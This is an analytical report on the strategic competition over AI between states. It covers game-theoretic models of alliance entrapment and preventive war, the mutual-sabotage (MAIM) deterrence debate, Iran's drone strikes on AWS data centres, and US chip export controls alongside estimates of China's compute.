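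Before China makes its offer, Washington can say how willing it is to fight. If it speaks publicly, nobody can rely on what it says. A reluctant United States that shares most of Taiwan's aims would pretend to be willing to get a better offer from China. A willing one with more moderate aims might hide its willingness so that Taiwan would settle. If Washington speaks only to Taiwan, it can be truthful under some conditions, including some in which the two want the same settlement. According to Feng, this is because tricking Taiwan into fighting alone would be too dangerous when a Chinese victory would also shift the future balance of power.

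War can still occur in this model when the United States is candid with its ally in private. China cannot hear the private message, so it sometimes makes a low offer in the hope that the Americans will stay out, and it is sometimes wrong. As the asset's value rises, China at first becomes more willing to take this gamble, but if the asset is valuable enough, China may prefer a certain share to the risk of losing everything.

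In the second version, only Taiwan knows how much the asset will matter, and it can signal this only by accepting or refusing China's offer. If Washington already thinks the asset is probably valuable enough to fight for, Taiwan refuses any low offer, even when it knows the asset is worth little, because refusing brings the Americans in. Washington understands this, so it learns nothing about the asset's value from a refusal. It acts on its earlier beliefs, which in the model lead it to fight. If China would lose too much in such a war, it makes a generous offer instead, which Taiwan accepts.

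Feng compares this with the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. The Nationalist government on Taiwan kept troops on small islands near the mainland. Washington wanted it to give them up and offered to blockade part of the Chinese coast in exchange, but the Nationalists refused. The United States made its own judgement about the islands and did not go to war over them. The case illustrates an ally trying, and failing, to draw its protector into a conflict, but it does not show that Taiwan would do the same over chips.

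Several of the model's assumptions make entrapment more likely. As Feng acknowledges, Taiwan's short-term and long-term interests never conflict in the model, and it cannot speak to China and the United States publicly. The second version also assumes that American help improves Taiwan's odds by more than the larger war damages the asset. A real Taiwanese government would have to weigh the destruction of its cities as well as its chances of victory, which could make a poor offer look much better than it does in the model.

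### Why an ally can exaggerate the danger from AI

A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable a model inside it will be or how soon it could give its owner a military advantage, and chip counts are only a rough guide. An outside state shown evidence of a secret AI program might be unable to tell whether the program was close to a decisive lead or was just a large commercial project.

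An ally that wants help can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose an outside state's true stake is 9, which in the earlier example is too low to justify backing an attack. If its ally persuades it that the stake is 36, the state sends a subsidy of 8 for a 50 percent chance of success. At its true stake, that chance is worth only 4.5, so the state loses 3.5 on average and has helped start a war.

Amegashie's result suggests that such an ally would want its protector to think that the rival's success would be disastrous, which raises the protector's stake, and that the rival is weak enough to beat, which raises the return on aid. The ally's most useful claim is therefore that the rival is still vulnerable but will soon be dangerous. This is also the usual argument for a preventive attack, and it may sometimes be true, so an outside state cannot dismiss it out of hand.

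The rival's incentives are less clear. Exaggerating its progress might discourage outside help, as in Amegashie's model, or frighten other states into sending more, and the rival cannot be sure which will happen.

The outside state's best protection is evidence it can check without relying on its ally, such as its own tests of the rival's publicly available models or intelligence from a second source. The United States can gather much of this evidence itself, while the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates may have to depend on American assessments. Deciding on aid in advance would stop an ally from gaining more aid by raising an alarm later, but AI capabilities can change greatly within a year, and a government that held to its original estimate could miss a real danger.

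## Threatening a rival's AI program

The belief that a rival is vulnerable now but will soon be dangerous can lead to war, even when it is correct and both sides share it. A state that expects to weaken may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, because it could not make a stronger rival keep its promises later. Some writers expect AI to put the United States and China in this position, and some of them think threats of sabotage could keep the peace.

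### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share a benefit worth 100 a year for two years. The winner of a war would take all of the remaining benefit, and the war would cost each side 30. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only a 10 percent chance next year, after its rival's AI had improved. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 30 = 110 to the declining state. If it stays at peace, the rising state can give it at most 100 this year. War next year would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20 to the declining state, so it would accept peace even if the rising state gave it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to the declining state, which is less than the 110 it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

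The rising state could prevent this war by promising the declining state 20 next year, if the declining state could rely on that promise. The declining state would then get 120, and the rising state would get 80 instead of the 30 it could expect from a war. But next year the rising state will have no reason to keep its promise, and both sides know this now. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

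The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent next year, a war would then be worth 20 to it, and the rising state would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace. The declining state could therefore get 120 by waiting and would have no reason to attack.

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the condition for a rivalry with no fixed end. Let the benefit be 1 in each period, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and let *c* be the declining state's loss from war. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before it. The declining state attacks if

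δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, only a hundredth of the war loss appears on the right-hand side. The loss has so little effect because it also weakens the declining state's bargaining position later. But the formula assumes that a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. If a later war would be hopeless, as in the two-year example, the loss from fighting now counts in full. Raising that loss from 30 to 50 makes the attack worth only 90, so the peace holds. Nuclear retaliation would be a far greater loss, which is the best reason to doubt that this logic would lead Washington or Beijing to attack the other.

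### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, and they want governments to preserve it because a standoff would delay superintelligence and make a loss of control less likely. The argument works only if rivals fear the outcome, can see it coming, and can disrupt the project without starting a ruinous war.

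Rivals may fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or that it will keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. But Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligent AI may dismiss it as science fiction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also share Fearon's doubt that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Delaney still puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone builds superintelligence at about 70 percent, because China has every reason to watch American progress closely. As AI improves,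 policymakers should become less likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but this progress does much less to answer Fearon's doubt about nuclear deterrence.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that fear of a shared disaster may not restrain the competitors at all. Suppose the first state to deploy a powerful system gains 100, the second gains nothing, and deployment carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each state loses 1,000. A state that expects its rival to deploy can expect −120 from going first (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000) and −200 from coming second. It therefore hurries to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the disaster is twice as large, the figures become −320 and −400, so going first is still better by 80. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region"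 and finds that it widens as the disaster gets worse.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute makes the same argument and calls faith in deterrence a "comforting delusion". This is a fair criticism of trying to deter a rival by building more chips and bigger models, but it is less convincing against MAIM, because sabotage harms only the state whose project it disables and so doesn't cancel out of the comparison. One of Tan's own remedies, making each developer privately liable for unsafe deployment, works for the same reason. Tan also assumes the race is already under way, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states that choose before it starts can sustain restraint if the danger is large enough.

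Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states detect a rival's bid for dominance through espionage at first and later through inspections, which they could demand by threatening sabotage. AI inspectors might report only whether a site was creating a destabilising model, without revealing company secrets. A state that knows what its rival is doing must still decide when to act. This is harder than responding to a nuclear strike, which is a single event, because a rival can add computing power in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

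Delaney answers with the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No one has defined which intrusion would lead NATO to shoot one down, yet the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show the rival its limits and leave time to negotiate. These are good answers to the problem of vague limits, but they help less against a sudden breakthrough, which could leave other states no time to respond. Very slow progress, on the other hand, might never give the leader an advantage worth attacking over. MAIM therefore fits best when AI advances rapidly over months or years.

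Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no current defence can protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying a very large one could take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. Critics doubt that sabotage would be enough to disrupt a project, since a determined front-runner could harden its sites or spread training across many of them. Delaney replies that these measures would take time and money, giving rivals a chance to catch up.

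Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Since the best Chinese models are only months behind, such a delay could remove much of the American lead. A state several years behind would gain far less from the same attack, so it might be less willing to risk one.

The most serious doubts are about escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to agree on a ladder of hostile acts, from espionage through covert and open sabotage to physical attacks and wider war, so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of a larger attack. They also propose building data centres far from cities, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that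 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Washington might also misread a serious threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Delaney thinks a settlement would be easier if China offered to limit its own program in return, since American leaders could then present a slowdown as a bargain rather than a surrender. Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that China would act if it expected to be disempowered, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these by the earlier 70 percent gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development. The estimates can be multiplied because each assumes that the previous step has happened, but the result is very sensitive to them. If each step had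 an 80 percent chance, the result would be 51 percent, and if each had a 50 percent chance, it would be 12.5 percent.

MAIM also conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' call for strong protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to keep them away from terrorists. Delaney notes that a government that favoured MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could watch its projects and disable them without missiles. But a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence would find it hard to keep other intruders out.

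### Promising not to use the advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. They consider it particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to dominate its adversaries. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adapt models by Fearon and the political scientist Robert Powell to ask what could make such a promise believable.

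In their game, state A, which stands for the United States, is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over state B. A is either aggressive or restrained, meaning it has nothing to gain from dominating B, and only A knows which. A moves first, sending a signal of restraint. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by *c*. If B stays at peace, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Domination is worth V_D to an aggressive A and lowers B's payoff by V_B, which is more than *c*. If A holds back, both get 0, apart from whatever A lost by sending the signal.

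In this example, the values are again invented: *c* = 30, V_B = 100 and V_D = 80. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent, because it would then lose more than 30 on average by waiting.

A might try to prove its good intentions by spending money it cannot get back. A restrained A would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 110, because it would also gain 80 later by dominating B. The aggressive A can therefore match any payment the restrained A would make, so B learns nothing. Regular payments over many years fail for the same reason. Spending can be informative in other crises, where mobilising troops shows that a state is willing to pay to get its way, but here the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from looking peaceful.

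A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty for using the advantage is at least 80, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using it, so B can stay at peace without knowing A's type. For the penalty to also reveal A's type, an aggressive A would have to refuse the promise and accept war. In the example, this happens only if the penalty is at least 110 and an aggressive A considers leaving the advantage unused at least as bad as the war.

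A penalty this large is hard to create. Public promises put a government's reputation at risk, but voters may forgive it for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state strong enough to dominate the world may no longer need other countries' goodwill. Patell and Guest prefer a more concrete penalty, such as a deposit of valuable assets that A hands over in advance and gets back only if it keeps its word. An outside state could hold the deposit, but A might take it back by force. The holder would also have to be willing to destroy the deposit just when A was at its most powerful, so an American ally that relied on Washington for protection would be a poor choice.

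Promises also have to survive changes of leadership. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a later government will value domination too highly for the penalty to restrain it. B then stays at peace only if

*p* ≤ *c*/V_B,

which is again 30 percent in the example. A more destructive war raises this limit, so a nuclear-armed A needs to offer less reassurance. If war would be worse for B than domination, B never attacks.

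Patell and Guest are more optimistic once they allow for B's uncertainty. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that A will get it, and a 60 percent chance that A would then use it against B. The chance of domination is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38 percent, and B attacks. If diplomacy and technical safeguards lowered the chance that A would use its advantage from 60 to 45 percent, the total would fall to about 29 percent, just low enough that B would not attack. One safeguard they propose is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, which could help even without Beijing's full trust.

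This works against MAIM, because the doubts that keep B from starting a war would also make it less willing to sabotage A's project. A government could still combine the two by reassuring its rival about its intentions while leaving its own projects open to inspection.

### What an outside state can add or refuse

In Patell and Guest's game, a preventive war always stops A from dominating B. A simple extension lets the attack succeed with probability *s*. B then attacks only if *s* × *p* × V_B exceeds *c*, where *p* is now the chance that A would dominate B if nobody stopped it. Suppose V_B is 100, *c* is 30, *p* is 40 percent, and B's own forces would succeed 60 percent of the time. The attack would save B 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24 on average, which is less than *c*, so B stays at peace.

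An outside state can change this result. Intelligence about the target or the use of a base might raise the chance of success to 90 percent, so that the attack saves B 36. Diplomatic cover, such as a vote against sanctions, might reduce B's cost from 30 to 20. Either would be enough to make B attack, and would make B's threat more believable if A knew about the support. A state already giving such support could make the attack unattractive again by closing its bases or by condemning the plan, as Kissinger proposed when Moscow was considering a strike on China's nuclear sites. It could also share evidence that A's project is less advanced than B fears. If that lowered *p* from 40 to 20 percent, B would not attack even with the base available.

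Whether the outside state wants to help depends partly on what B would do alone. Suppose stopping A's program is worth 20 to the outside state, and helping would expose it to an expected loss of 8 from retaliation. If B would attack anyway, help raises the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. That is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6, less than the expected loss, so the outside state does better to let B attack alone. But if B would not attack without help, helping is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, or 10 after the loss from retaliation. Helping would still be a mistake if the outside state lost more than 10 from the wider war.

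An outside state therefore has more reason to help a hesitant ally than a determined one, so a determined ally has a reason to seem hesitant. Likewise, when there are several outside states, all of them benefit if the program stops, but A's retaliation falls mainly on the state that provides the base. Each may wait for another to volunteer, unless they can act together and share the risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if "any" rival considers its AI project an unacceptable risk. This could include states with no hope of winning the race. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading project, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. If five states each had an independent 10 percent chance of sabotaging a project, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. This combined risk might make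 the leader more cautious than any single threat could.

With more potential saboteurs, a state is also more likely to blame the wrong one for an attack. Washington, for example, might mistake a third state's covert attack for Beijing's and retaliate against China. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI could help third parties spread deception, making it harder for leaders in a crisis to know who had attacked them. An outside state trying to stop a dangerous project quietly could therefore start a war it wanted to avoid.

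### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. By that account, nothing comparable happened in the war of June 2025.

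The strikes followed American and Israeli bombing of Iran and were not an attempt to stop a frontier AI project. Iran's exact motive is less certain. The same Tom's Hardware headline includes the words "Iran confirms it targeted Amazon cloud infrastructure", which suggests that the sites were hit deliberately. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because of American military work there, but this claim needs better confirmation. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

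Amazon divides each of its regions into zones of one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. The strikes put two of the three Emirati zones out of service. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* reports that the authorities cut power to a burning site, and Amazon said that water from firefighting caused further damage.

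Early reports made the damage look manageable. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. The article also noted that guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders rather than missiles, and that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. A region's spare capacity is therefore much less useful against a military campaign than against a fire or power failure.

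The longer-term damage was more serious. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Hindustan Times reported in mid-September that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline (*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Two days later, Tangermann reported that some customers were permanently losing their data (*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

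These attacks support the view that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. A six-month outage matches the delay Delaney uses to define successful sabotage. But Amazon could move customers elsewhere, and the companies developing the most advanced American models have most of their computing power in the United States. Disabling one of their projects would take a much larger attack on American territory.

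The strikes are also weak evidence about escalation between nuclear powers, because Iran was already at war when it launched them. They are better evidence of the risk to countries that host a rival's computers. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran, but Iran's strikes set fire to data centres in the Emirates. A Gulf government that refused to help attack an AI program might still lose data centres in the retaliation, so refusing would protect it less than it would protect a country with no foreign data centres.

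## What chip export controls restrict and what they have achieved

Export controls can hold back a rival's AI program without an attack, but they work more slowly than sabotage. A government stops companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to the rival. The United States has restricted such sales to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules almost every year. Even so, smugglers and foreign data centres supply a good part of China's compute.

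### One chip and the American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. Advanced AI chips are item 3A090, and computers containing them are item 4A090. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Since October 2023, the main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800.

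Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. This is more than three times the threshold, so anyone who wants to send an H200 to China needs a licence.

Until January 2026, officials reviewed such applications with a "presumption of denial", which meant they would normally refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The H200 meets both conditions, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it still faces the presumption of denial.

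For a chip such as Nvidia's H200, the exporter must also promise that shipments to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States and will not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that a banned company cannot use the chips remotely.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces the presumption of denial, so it has a better chance of getting a licence if the data centre is in China.

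Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so controls only on exports from the United States would not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments by requiring American licences for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Because leading chip factories all use American tools, Washington can forbid a Taiwanese factory to supply a Chinese customer. In December 2024 the bureau added two more rules of this kind and put high-bandwidth memory on its control list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

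### How American policy changed

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the first rule, of October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It defined an advanced chip by both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China whose slower connections put it outside the definition. In October 2023 the bureau removed connection speed from the definition, which brought the H800 under the controls, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The bureau said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones that matter most for military advantage.

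In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could import chips easily, China and other countries of concern would be denied them, and most other countries had quotas. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally withdrew the rule, including its control on model weights, in November 2026.

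Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20, which was weak enough to comply with the 2023 rule. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports, and a January 2026 rule put this into effect. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". In May 2026 the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according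 to Forkast. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. The bureau once advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the new rule a significant policy shift. The bureau now maintains that its rules have barred such rentals since 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*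 (2026) openly mocks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence when a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule counts sites together if they share work. For example, a provider might rent a Chinese company 500 H200s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites share work, the provider needs a licence because together they supply 15.8 million.

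If a data centre will not tell a chip seller who owns the companies that rent from it, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. This could become a loophole, because the same chips can train language models and an outsider would struggle to tell which use they were put to.

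The rule also affects countries it does not target. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to about 40 other countries for which advanced chip exports require a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" customers of chip factories, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have separate approval.

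### Tracking chips and restricting machines

In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three more chip bills to the annual defence bill. The measures were not yet law, but they probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking machines.

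The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a means of checking where exported chips are. One option is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a computer at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This is accurate enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

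The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track processors' locations. This makes the association's claim hard to defend.

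The bill would also let the department choose weaker methods, such as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason. The committee version of March 2026 also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, during which chips could still be exported without tracking.

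Chipmaking machines matter because China could escape the chip controls by making its own chips. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. But Chinese factories can still buy many older machines, and China will provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2026. Under the Match Act, the United States would first negotiate with its allies and then apply its own controls to their companies. An earlier draft would have stopped firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that the final version lets them do so with American permission. A servicing ban would have put pressure on China much faster than a ban on new sales,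 because machines already in Chinese factories need maintenance.

### China's controls

China has responded with export controls on minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in missiles and electric cars. In October 2025 it added five more and, copying the American foreign direct product rule, claimed control for the first time over products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths.

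China has suspended many of these measures. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, it suspended the October 2025 controls for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times (*China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It has also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. The licence requirement for the seven rare earths remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users also remains, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

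Because the extensions last only two months, Beijing can quickly bring the restrictions back if the United States tightens its own. By adding a new chip rule, Washington therefore risks losing minerals that US weapons makers need.

### How much compute China has

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute. This estimate includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figure for China's share, which excludes both, is just over 5 percent and has fallen over time.

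*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives another estimate, an upper limit on how much China could rent. It starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts, among other things, sales to China, sales to companies that offer no cloud services, and computing set aside for leading American laboratories. That leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent. Chinese customers certainly don't rent all of them, but the figure shows how large renting could have become without the November rule.

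| What the estimate covers | Estimate | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% of the world total | End of 2025 | Depends on sales estimates for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei |
| All compute available to China, including smuggled and rented (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | Around the end of 2025 | 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million |
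| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Compute for rent worldwide | 9 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | An upper limit on what China could rent |

These estimates can be combined only roughly. Epoch's smuggling report implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones gives almost 1.9 million. If ChinaTalk's total is right, the remaining 0.9 million or so would be mostly rented, and smuggling and renting would together account for more than half of the compute available to China. The ranges are wide enough that the true share could be much smaller, but it is clearly too large to ignore.

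Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling, which raised the estimate to about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and got about 700,000.

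The first method depends most on the detection rate. Epoch estimates that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling. If 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 2 million at 10 percent. Averaging the two methods gives a narrower range than either gives alone. That range may be too narrow, because the same chips can appear in both counts and the same mistake could affect both.

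Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. This is weaker evidence of smuggling than an indictment because countries often record the same trade differently, but the gap is very large.

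### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Chinese companies have greatly increased their output of AI chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025 all Chinese makers delivered a total of 1.65 million AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*).

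These figures are chip counts and don't measure performance. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese data-centre chips are still five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's, a range so wide that the estimate seems very rough. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is better evidence of the gap, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's measured in compute. Developers' choices also suggest a gap. WireScreen, a supply-chain data company, reports that only 2 of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

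The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That comparison is old, and a small gap on a test where both score near the maximum can hide a larger gap on harder tasks. Still, it fits with Qian's more recent finding that Chinese models are only months behind.

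It is hard to say how much of this lag the controls cause, because Chinese laboratories might still be behind American ones for lack of money or experience even if they could buy chips freely. Several of China's best-known models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, were trained on Nvidia chips that complied with the export rules, so they show what developers could do within those rules, not what they could do without American chips.

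### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls can point out that China's share of the world's compute has fallen while the total has grown quickly. Huawei cannot make up the difference because it lacks foreign memory and the best lithography machines. More compute lets a country train larger models and run more copies of them, which would matter a great deal if many copies could do research or break into computer networks at once. Supporters see smuggling chips and renting compute as reasons to enforce the rules better, because closing those routes would worsen China's shortage.

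Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that would make the controls useless. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and domestic chipmakers struggled to find customers. The controls gave those chipmakers a protected market, and their rising sales are consistent with the critics' argument.

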